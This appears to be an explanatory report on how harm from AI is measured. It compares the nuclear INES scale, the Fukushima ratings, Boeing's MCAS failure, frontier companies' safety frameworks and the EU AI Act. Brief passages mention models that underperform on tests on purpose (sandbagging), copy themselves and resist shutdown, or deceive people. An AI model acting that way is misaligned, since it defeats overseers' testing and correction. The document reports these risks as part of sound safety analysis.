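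Even the numerator is uncertain because, as Hoffmann explains, one entry may record a single harm or a series that journalists joined into one story. The database relies on press coverage, so it overrepresents striking cases, and it can hardly capture harms that do not occur as separate incidents, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in education.

Miles driven are an obvious denominator for measuring harm from driverless cars. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Companies must report fastest when a crash involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. If such a comparison found 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless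 miles, the driverless cars would have had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Injury crashes are a good unit partly because they are common enough to compare. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average human driving would produce about three deaths. With numbers that small, chance could easily hide or exaggerate a difference in death rates. The injury rate is therefore better evidence about ordinary safety than about the rare crash that kills several people. It also omits any harm that doesn't involve a crash, as when a stalled driverless car blocks an ambulance.

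### Why expected harm hides disasters

A common way to combine likely small harms with unlikely large ones is to calculate expected harm:

E = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i in a year and sᵢ is its severity, for example in deaths. A system that kills two people every year has an expected harm of two deaths a year. So does a system that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 200,000 people and otherwise kills nobody.

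After 20 years, the first system has killed 40 people. The second has a 99.98% chance of having killed no one, in which case an analyst relying on its record would estimate its expected harm at zero. If the true probability of disaster were ten times higher, the expected harm would be 20 deaths a year, but the chance of no deaths over the 20 years would still be 99.8%. The formula therefore depends most on the probability of disaster, which is the hardest number to estimate from experience. Even with the correct probability, the total doesn't distinguish a steady loss from a possible catastrophe.

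One correction is to weight large harms more heavily, for example by squaring the severity before multiplying. The first system then scores 4 and the second 400,000. However, the data provide no basis for choosing an exponent of 2 over 1.2, and the choice can determine the result.

Aviation sets a separate limit for each level of harm instead of adding harms together. Engineers classify possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. By the usual standards, a major failure should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight-hours, a hazardous one less than once in ten million, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. A low rate of small failures doesn't justify exceeding the limit for large ones. The limits also imply a weighting, since a catastrophic failure has to be 10,000 times rarer than a major one.

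These classes apply to failures engineers imagine during design, while the nuclear industry's best-known scale applies to events that have already happened. Both scales have failed, for different reasons.

### How the nuclear scale works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Its seven levels run from "anomaly" to "major accident", and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl is rated Level 7 and Three Mile Island Level 5.

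The IAEA's *INES: The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) gives the rules for rating an event. Officials judge the event's effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation inside a plant, and "defence in depth", meaning the layers of protection that should stop an accident from developing. The highest of the three results becomes the rating.

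For large accidents, the unit is the amount of radioactive material released, not the dose people receive. Evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe failure at the plant, so a scale based on doses would make a well-managed disaster look minor. The same reasoning applies to the bank's payment, where the customer's net loss is zero only because somebody recovered the money.

Because different radioactive substances do different amounts of damage, officials convert each release into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, measured in terabecquerels. They multiply the amount of caesium-137 released by 40 and the amount of plutonium-239 by 10,000. Level 5 begins at about 500 terabecquerels, Level 6 at about 5,000 and Level 7 at about 50,000.

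Doses still matter in smaller events. One death from radiation puts an event at Level 4 or higher, more than three deaths at Level 5, and more than about 30 at Level 6. A worker's death from a fall at a nuclear plant doesn't affect the rating, because INES covers only radiation.

INES also covers near misses, but only up to Level 3. The IAEA explains that if ratings depended on actual consequences alone, most failures of equipment and procedure would be at Level 0, and the scale would be useless for telling them apart. The cap keeps near misses below actual accidents, which seems sensible, but it also means that a plant one step from meltdown can't be rated above Level 3 until radioactive material escapes or a barrier fails.

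On its web page *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, the IAEA describes INES as a voluntary tool for communicating with the public and advises against using it to compare safety records or trigger an emergency response.

### Fukushima's four ratings

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three of the six reactors had been running. Over the next month Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), rated the accident four times. The Government of Japan (2011) later set out the sequence in a report to the IAEA:

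| Date | Level | Basis for the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March | 3 | Emergency cooling had failed at Units 1 and 2 |
| 12 March | 4 | Over 0.1% of the radioactive material in the Unit 1 core had escaped |
| 18 March | 5 | Several percent had escaped, and Units 2 and 3 showed fuel damage |
| 12 April | 7 | The total release was hundreds of thousands of terabecquerels |

The first rating, Level 3 ("serious incident"), was the highest the rules allowed for an event with no known release. It was a fair description of what had happened by 16:36, when NISA established that emergency cooling had failed, but a very poor guide to what followed that evening. NISA's later analysis suggests that the fuel in Unit 1 was uncovered by about 17:00 and began to melt afterwards. The IAEA's manual tells officials to base a provisional rating on what has occurred so far, but people who hear a rating during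 an emergency mostly want to know what will happen next.

The unit also changed. The ratings of 12 and 18 March were based on the share of a reactor core's material that had escaped, while the April rating was based on the total amount released into the air. INES permits both measures, but the total was harder to obtain. NISA had to infer it from an analysis of the reactors' condition, while a separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, estimated it by working backwards from radiation measurements.

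The number of events also changed. Before April, the authorities had recorded eight incidents at the Daiichi plant and neighbouring Fukushima Daini, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011). The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) notes that Units 1, 2 and 3 were each rated Level 5 until NISA merged them into a single Level 7 event. Unit 4 kept its separate Level 3 rating.

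Merging several releases into one event can raise the rating without any new harm. Three releases of 2,000 terabecquerels are each Level 5 when rated separately, but Level 6 when rated together. At Fukushima, merging probably mattered less than the new estimate of the release. NISA's total was 370,000 terabecquerels, so an even split between the three reactors would have put each one above 120,000, well inside Level 7.

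The conversion factors had a large effect on that total. Japan's economy ministry (METI) published the calculation in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). NISA estimated a release of 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine and 6,100 of caesium. The conversion factor for caesium was 40, which raised its contribution to about 240,000. Caesium made up less than 5% of the radioactivity in the calculation but about 65% of the figure used for the rating. The Commission's data gave a total of 630,000 terabecquerels, 70% higher than NISA's, but the two bodies agreed on the level. Wide levels are useful because experts can announce a rating before they settle the exact amount.

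The wide top level was less helpful for comparing Fukushima with Chernobyl. Both accidents were rated Level 7, but METI put Chernobyl's release at 5.2 million terabecquerels and stressed that Fukushima's was about a tenth of that. If the tenfold steps had continued, Level 8 would have begun at 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at five million, so Chernobyl would have been at Level 9 and Fukushima at Level 7 or 8. An alternative scale described in Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* has no top level. It calculates magnitude as log₁₀(20 × R), where R is the release in terabecquerels, which gives about 6.9 to 7.1 for Fukushima and 8.0 for Chernobyl.

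Most of the rise in NISA's Fukushima rating from 3 to 7 has an innocent explanation, although it looks like a cover-up. NISA applied rules that others had written years earlier, and it called every rating provisional. It did worst in waiting 25 days between the last two ratings, and the Government of Japan conceded that the Level 7 rating should have come sooner.

Authorities evacuated people despite the low early ratings. When the IAEA (2011) announced the Level 4 rating on 12 March, an estimated 30,000 people had already left the area around Fukushima Daini. The IAEA warns against basing evacuation on the rating. If the authorities had done so, the delay in raising it could have been far more dangerous. An AI company that ties its emergency measures to confirmed harm would risk the same kind of delay.

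### The 737 MAX and the pilots who were supposed to react

The Fukushima officials were slow to measure a harm that had already occurred, while Boeing's engineers misjudged a harm before it happened because they assumed pilots would stop it.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

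The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had considered the possibility of MCAS activating by mistake and moving the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing classified this as "major", a class for failures that may reduce control or add to the crew's workload but are less serious than hazardous or catastrophic ones.

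Boeing reasoned that pilots would quickly notice the moving trim wheel, the heavier controls or the changing flight path. They would correct the movement and, if it continued, use a memorised procedure to cut power to the stabiliser motor. US guidance allowed Boeing to assume a prompt and correct response, and the company made the same assumptions for all its models.

It did test them in a simulator, where engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it and pilots responded. But the engineers did not simulate the faults that might set MCAS off, such as a broken sensor. A false reading from that sensor would also produce warnings about airspeed and altitude and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to deal with instead of the several confusing ones that a real failure would cause at once. In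 March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the plane's handling near a stall at low speed. Pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

In October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX began to read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. On one flight, the crew realized that the plane was trimming itself nose-down and cut power to the trim motor. The captain switched it back on, but the problem returned, so the captain switched it off again and the crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light.

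The pilots on that flight coped, so the near miss could have seemed to support the "major" classification. On the plane's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes before losing control. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but the plane was already badly out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor had power again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

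Under the usual aviation limits, Boeing's assumption had to hold almost every time. Suppose MCAS activated by mistake once in 100,000 flight-hours, the most that the "major" class normally allows. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion flight-hours, crews could fail to recover no more than once in 10,000 activations. Two of the three crews that the NTSB describes failed. Three flights can't establish a failure rate, especially as investigators studied them because of the crashes, but two failures so close together would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were one in 10,000.

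Hindsight may make Boeing's assumption look more careless than it was, since regulators accepted it and other aircraft had relied on it. However, the NTSB cites a warning from before the crashes, a 2002 study by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry that found no available method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. The study called for better ways to check assumptions about how people respond to failures. The NTSB thought such methods probably existed by 2019, but certification still did not require them.

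The wrong class also affected the design, because a failure's class determines how much protection engineers must build in. Under aviation rules, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, yet one bad sensor could activate MCAS. If Boeing had classed mistaken activation as potentially catastrophic, it would have found relying on one sensor very hard to justify. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before they assume that pilots will respond correctly. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing submitted a new integrated safety assessment for MCAS, dated August 2020, and the board accepted it.

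A company that relies on a person to approve an AI agent's actions makes a similar assumption. Hoffmann includes failures of human oversight among six ways AI systems cause harm. If the hospital group had expected pharmacists to catch any wrong medication list, it might have classed corrupted records as a nuisance. It could instead have rated the failure twice, once for when a pharmacist notices in time and once for when nobody does. To use the lower rating, it would need evidence that pharmacists catch these errors on an ordinary busy shift, with other alarms going off.

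## How AI companies define harm levels and capability thresholds

Frontier AI companies mostly describe something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model can do it. Most of them also define the harm they are worried about, sometimes with a number, but the ability triggers the safeguards. Boeing's engineers instead began with a failure, judged how much harm it would do, and used that judgement to decide how much protection the plane needed.

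### Why companies measure ability

Most of the harms that worry these companies have never happened, so nobody can set a limit by counting them. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI accepts that a new kind of risk may call for significant safeguards before anyone is harmed. Waiting until there are harms to count could also mean acting too late. Older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a global or irreversible harm leaves little chance to learn.

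OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the model to severe harm, and a test that closely follows the relevant ability and can be run before release. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021. And it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. Three dangers currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

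Requiring a test makes sense in a system that relies on tests, but a danger can fail this condition merely because nobody has built the test yet. OpenAI keeps a second list of less developed dangers for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere, a Canadian developer, excludes nuclear and self-replication risks altogether because it considers the studies of them methodologically immature. Immature studies leave the size of those risks uncertain, so they don't justify assuming the risks are small.

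OpenAI's threshold for the size of harm excludes far more. The hospital agent in the earlier example contributed to four deaths and the freight agent cost its customers $600 million, yet both accidents fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve. Still, a company could follow the framework fully while its agents did moderate damage every day.

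### From a test score to a death

Suppose a company wants to estimate how many more people would die each year because its model helps groups make biological weapons. In its simplest form, the calculation is

D = n × q × (p₁ − p₀) × s

Here n is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, and q is the share of them that get past the company's safeguards. A group's chance of success is p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, and s is the number of deaths per successful attack.

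In an invented example, 10 groups attempt an attack each year and 1 in 20 gets past the safeguards. The model raises a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people. D is then 22.5 deaths a year. If 50 groups try and half get past the safeguards, D is 1,125, fifty times as great, although the model would score the same on every test of its abilities.

Capability tests mainly help to estimate p₁, and even that estimate can be wrong. A score may be too low because the testers didn't draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests with added software and computing power, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing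 out a dangerous ability than the company's own testers. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Companies differ widely in how well they explain their methods for drawing out a model's abilities during testing. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its explanation and gave five other companies zero.

A score can also be too high because the test is easier than the real task. A model that answers questions about growing a virus may not be able to guide a beginner whose cultures keep dying. OpenAI describes its routine tests as proxies. It uses low scores to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but does not treat a high score as proof that it has. OpenAI then also considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and tests by outside organisations, before making what it calls a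 "holistic judgment".

This approach is sound only if the low scores come from thorough testing, because a low score on a weak test rules out very little. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule that out. Under that policy, weak tests can lead to extra safeguards, which the company can avoid only by producing better evidence.

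Even a very capable model may not enable its user to cause serious harm. OpenAI notes that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, so good advice on bomb design might barely change p₁. Google partly accounts for this in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is based on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources in particular scenarios. This is a more direct measure of what users could actually do than an exam score, but it is slower and more expensive to test.

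The remaining terms, n, q and s, depend on the world outside the model. More people may try to misuse the model, and somebody may publish a way around its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 companies they assessed had little or nothing in their frameworks about monitoring such changes. Google scored highest, at 50%, and Meta scored 25% for recognising that misuse may become cheaper.

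The formula also assumes a human attacker. When an agent causes harm on its own, the danger depends partly on its tendencies and partly on what people have connected it to. Anthropic allows for this in its threshold for misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The threshold covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act alone and deceive people. A model could therefore cross it without further training if the company gave it more access. For autonomous systems, this is a better design than a threshold based on ability alone, although it requires the company to keep track of every use.

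### What the frameworks currently contain

The table compares five companies' wording. The entries for Meta and xAI use the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, so either company may have changed its text since. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Harm unit | Domains | Levels | Baseline | Required response |
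| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Tools of 2021 for weapons; research in 2024 for self-improvement | High: safeguards, mostly before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
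| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Cyber; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Tiers 1 to 3, except for manipulation | Tools of 2021 for CBRN Tier 2 | No release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | No number; COVID-19 is the comparison for new weapons | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned systems; automated research | One threshold for each danger | Best AI models of 2023 for new weapons | Maintain protections and publish risk reports; delay development in specified circumstances |
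| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | "Significant" and "severe" harm, without numbers | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Tracked and Critical | No generative AI, for misuse | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release; add a safety case at Critical |
| Meta, from Stelling and colleagues | Catastrophic outcomes described in words | Cyber, chemical and biological | Moderate, High and Critical | The model must "uniquely enable" the outcome | Stop development if safeguards fail |
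| xAI, from Stelling and colleagues | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction; attacks on infrastructure; loss of control, with no limit set | Final text dropped the draft's specific thresholds | — | May temporarily shut down the system |

Google's two levels show the problem with leaving out numbers. Google added the tracked level in April 2026 to cover harm that is "significant but not severe", but it gives no figure for either word. A reader can't tell whether an attack that killed 100 people would be significant or severe, so they can't tell whether a model that made such attacks more likely would need the safety case that Google requires at the critical level.

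Anthropic also gives few figures. It describes catastrophic risk as the risk of harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new biological and chemical weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people, but this is the only one of its four thresholds with even a rough scale. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples.

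Anthropic and OpenAI do, however, put numbers on the speed of research. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if AI progress reaches double its previous rate, probably because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold partly at a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

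Companies can measure research speed from their own records, which may be why thresholds for it tend to include numbers. The worry is that faster research will produce other dangerous abilities before anyone is ready, so this threshold is even further from direct harm than the one for biological weapons. Research speed isn't straightforward to measure either, and Anthropic admits that its threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

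Companies differ in how much of their response they decide in advance. OpenAI's Critical level, so far applied only to Astra, calls for a halt, but OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending it. Google may wait until a model reaches a level to choose specific safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft and Amazon list safeguards against misuse without specifying which apply at each level of ability. An outsider who learned that one of their models had become more dangerous would therefore struggle to predict what the company had to do.

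### OpenAI's two units

OpenAI now has two definitions of serious harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at 200 billion, the second definition's thresholds are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for financial damage.

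OpenAI's governance framework and its Preparedness Framework serve different purposes. The governance framework is OpenAI's document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures that OpenAI uses. The governance framework is also OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. When it published the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

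Anthropic also has two documents. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. This is reasonable, because a company may want to plan for dangers that no law mentions. But a reference to "OpenAI's definition" of serious harm is ambiguous unless it specifies which OpenAI document the definition comes from.

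The definitions also differ in what they count. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 people would exceed the governance figure but fall far short of the Preparedness one. An accident that gravely injured 3,000 people but killed nobody would meet the Preparedness definition without reaching the governance figure of 50 deaths. A hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each would kill 4,000 people, although no single incident would exceed 50. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify whether severe harm has to come from one event. The governance definition mentions a single incident, but OpenAI introduces that figure with the word "including", so OpenAI could still count such a series.

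Each definition also implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. In the governance figures, 50 deaths are equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million per death. The lowest reading of the Preparedness figures gives $100 million per death. OpenAI didn't present either rate as the value of a life, but the difference could matter to someone who used the limits to compare accidents. Ten deaths are 20% of the governance limit and a $500 million loss is 50% of it, so the loss looks worse. On the same reading of the Preparedness limits, the deaths are 0.5% and the loss is 0.25%, so the deaths look worse.

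Although the frameworks' units of harm differ, their main capability thresholds are almost the same. For biological and chemical weapons, the Preparedness Framework's High level and the governance framework's Tier 2 both require that a model give a novice meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known threat. The Critical level and Tier 3 both include helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The top cyber thresholds are worded almost identically.

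If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from the unit of harm, a much smaller unit would normally have produced lower thresholds, since a weaker model could contribute to 50 deaths. A calculation could still give the same thresholds if the ability to help a novice make a known weapon is the point at which both 50 deaths and 5,000 become much more likely. OpenAI doesn't publish a calculation that would show whether this is the case. The units seem mainly to determine which dangers each document covers, and experts seem to set the thresholds by judgement.

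### Fixed and moving baselines

A model's contribution to harm depends on p₀, the chance that a group would have succeeded without the model, so somebody has to define what "without the model" means.

OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is fixed at 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A fixed baseline captures risk that builds up gradually across models. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 1% chance of making a weapon, and the best model in each of the next five years adds one percentage point, bringing the chance to 6%. If the company acts when the chance is three points above the 2021 figure, it acts in the third year, whereas it would never act if it applied the same threshold to each model's increase over the one before.

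The companies use different baselines. Anthropic measures a model's help with new weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Those included GPT-4, so Anthropic's baseline contains some AI assistance that OpenAI's excludes. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, but it has no date, so it could change if laboratory services became cheaper or other software improved.

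A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. To test a model against the tools of 2021, researchers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, and fewer people will have learned the subject that way. Eventually almost every new model will beat the old tools, and the threshold will no longer separate the most dangerous models from the rest. The company then needs to add higher thresholds. If it updates the baseline instead, it stops counting the risk that has built up since the original date.

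A company that measures thresholds against a fixed baseline may still use a moving one when it decides how to respond. Google measures misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses in OpenAI's framework and in an earlier version of Anthropic's. Meta makes the comparison earlier, because its strictest response applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

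This reasoning makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little if anyone can already download another that gives the same dangerous help. But when every company reasons this way, Company A releases a model because B's is already public, and B sees no point in restricting its own because A's is now public too. Both can truthfully describe their added risk as small while the total risk stays high. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

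Anthropic has added checks that make its use of this argument visible but don't limit the total risk. If it relies partly on the argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power over the board's membership, must approve the risk report.

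Even with a fixed baseline, a company can express the increase in risk as a relative change or as an absolute amount. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) critique of Anthropic's earlier policy, recommends the absolute amount. If one model raises the yearly probability of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million, and another raises it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, both double the risk, but the second adds a thousand times as much.

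### How twelve frameworks scored

In a study published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher gave the initial scores in each group, two others reviewed them all, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

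Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18%, the median, and xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with 11%, 10% and 8%. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

Anthropic's score of 34% measures how well its written framework meets a deliberately demanding standard, not what share of its risks it manages. Because the researchers scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, a company could score well despite breaking detailed promises, or badly despite excellent unpublished practices. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's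 framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place with some caution.

Comparing the companies with each other gives the best evidence that they could do more. A company that adopted the strongest passage any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Because competitors have already written every part of that framework, a company would find it hard to argue that any single part was impractical, though combining them all might still be difficult.

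Companies also scored badly on setting risk thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues call risk tolerances. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta led because it describes in some detail the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. None of the twelve companies stated what probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity, and none documented a process for choosing a limit.

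OpenAI's "thousands of people" defines how bad a severe harm would be, but a limit also requires an acceptable probability. The definition doesn't specify whether OpenAI would accept a one in a thousand chance of causing such harm each year, or one in a million. Two executives who agreed on the definition and the probability of harm could therefore still disagree about whether to release the model.

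NVIDIA came closest to calculating risk, which it defined as likelihood × severity × observability, but the researchers found no clear connection between its scores and the particular ways its models might cause harm.

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, ranks the companies differently. It covers safety practices more broadly, using 33 indicators in the edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference partly to Google's frequent use of discretionary phrases, such as saying that it "may" update something. The framework scores are probably the better guide to what a company has promised, but the broader index is more useful for judging what it does.

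### Words or numbers

Companies have a serious case for describing their thresholds in words. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, when it stopped using tests specified in advance, it explained that such tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Stating a limit as a number can also make a risk seem better understood than it is. If experts' estimates of a risk range from one in a hundred to one in a million, they will disagree about whether it exceeds a limit of one in 10,000.

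Definitions of harm written in words can also be precise. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for describing its unacceptable outcomes in words, but gave Google DeepMind only 10% on the same criterion because it left "severe harm" undefined. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a company network that has all the latest security updates and requires more than a password to log in. Experts could disagree about whether a model was able to carry out that attack, but they would be assessing the same scenario.

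Critics such as Stelling and colleagues reply that a company that states no limit still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can't examine an unstated limit or tell when the company relaxes it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's 2025 edition, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

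Other industries set numerical limits for disasters. IAPS cites a survey of limits for events that kill at least 1,000 people, in which the maximum tolerable frequency ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per year. The highest limit is a million times the lowest, so AI companies have no single accepted standard to copy.

The argument about uncertainty is strongest for the probability of a catastrophe, but companies also use words instead of numbers for quantities that are much easier to define. A company can say how many deaths it counts as severe without forecasting anything. xAI did so in one line, and OpenAI has done it twice. Google could give figures for "significant" and "severe" even if its probability estimates remained rough.

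Safeguards are also easier to measure than catastrophes. A company can hire people to try to get around them and count how often they succeed within a given time. Yet Stelling and colleagues found no company with a meaningful numerical standard, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Anthropic points out that attackers adapt, so a good result would not guarantee the same result later, but a company could repeat the test every few months. In the earlier calculation, cutting the share of groups that evade the safeguards from one half to 1 in 20 reduces expected deaths by 90%, whatever the other figures are.

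## How laws define serious AI harm, and what the definitions miss

Companies write their own capability thresholds and can change them. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that define serious harm and require companies to report it to a public authority. Most of these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm. The definitions also differ, so the same accident can be a serious incident in the European Union but not reportable in California.

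### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. As the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
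- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the definition, which sets no other numerical threshold. The definition covers only harm that has already occurred. Fundamental rights are a partial exception, because a company can break an anti-discrimination law before anyone notices the effects.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes some of the wording easier to apply. For example, harm to health is serious if it puts someone in hospital. Damage to property is serious if the object no longer works, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. By this test, an AI system that ruins a €500 phone causes serious harm, but one that does €1 million of damage to a €50 million ship doesn't. The draft also lists other factors, such as people's livelihoods, so an official could still classify the damage to the ship as serious. For breaches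 of rights, the draft covers only significant interference "on a large scale" and doesn't define that scale.

These rules require reports from providers of "high-risk" systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or built into certain regulated products. Providers have 15 days to report in most cases, 10 days after a death, and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which can include conduct that is likely to harm people in several countries but has not yet done so. The Commission's draft restricts how early this provision could catch harm, because it applies the provision only to events that are also serious incidents.

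The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the definition of a serious incident.

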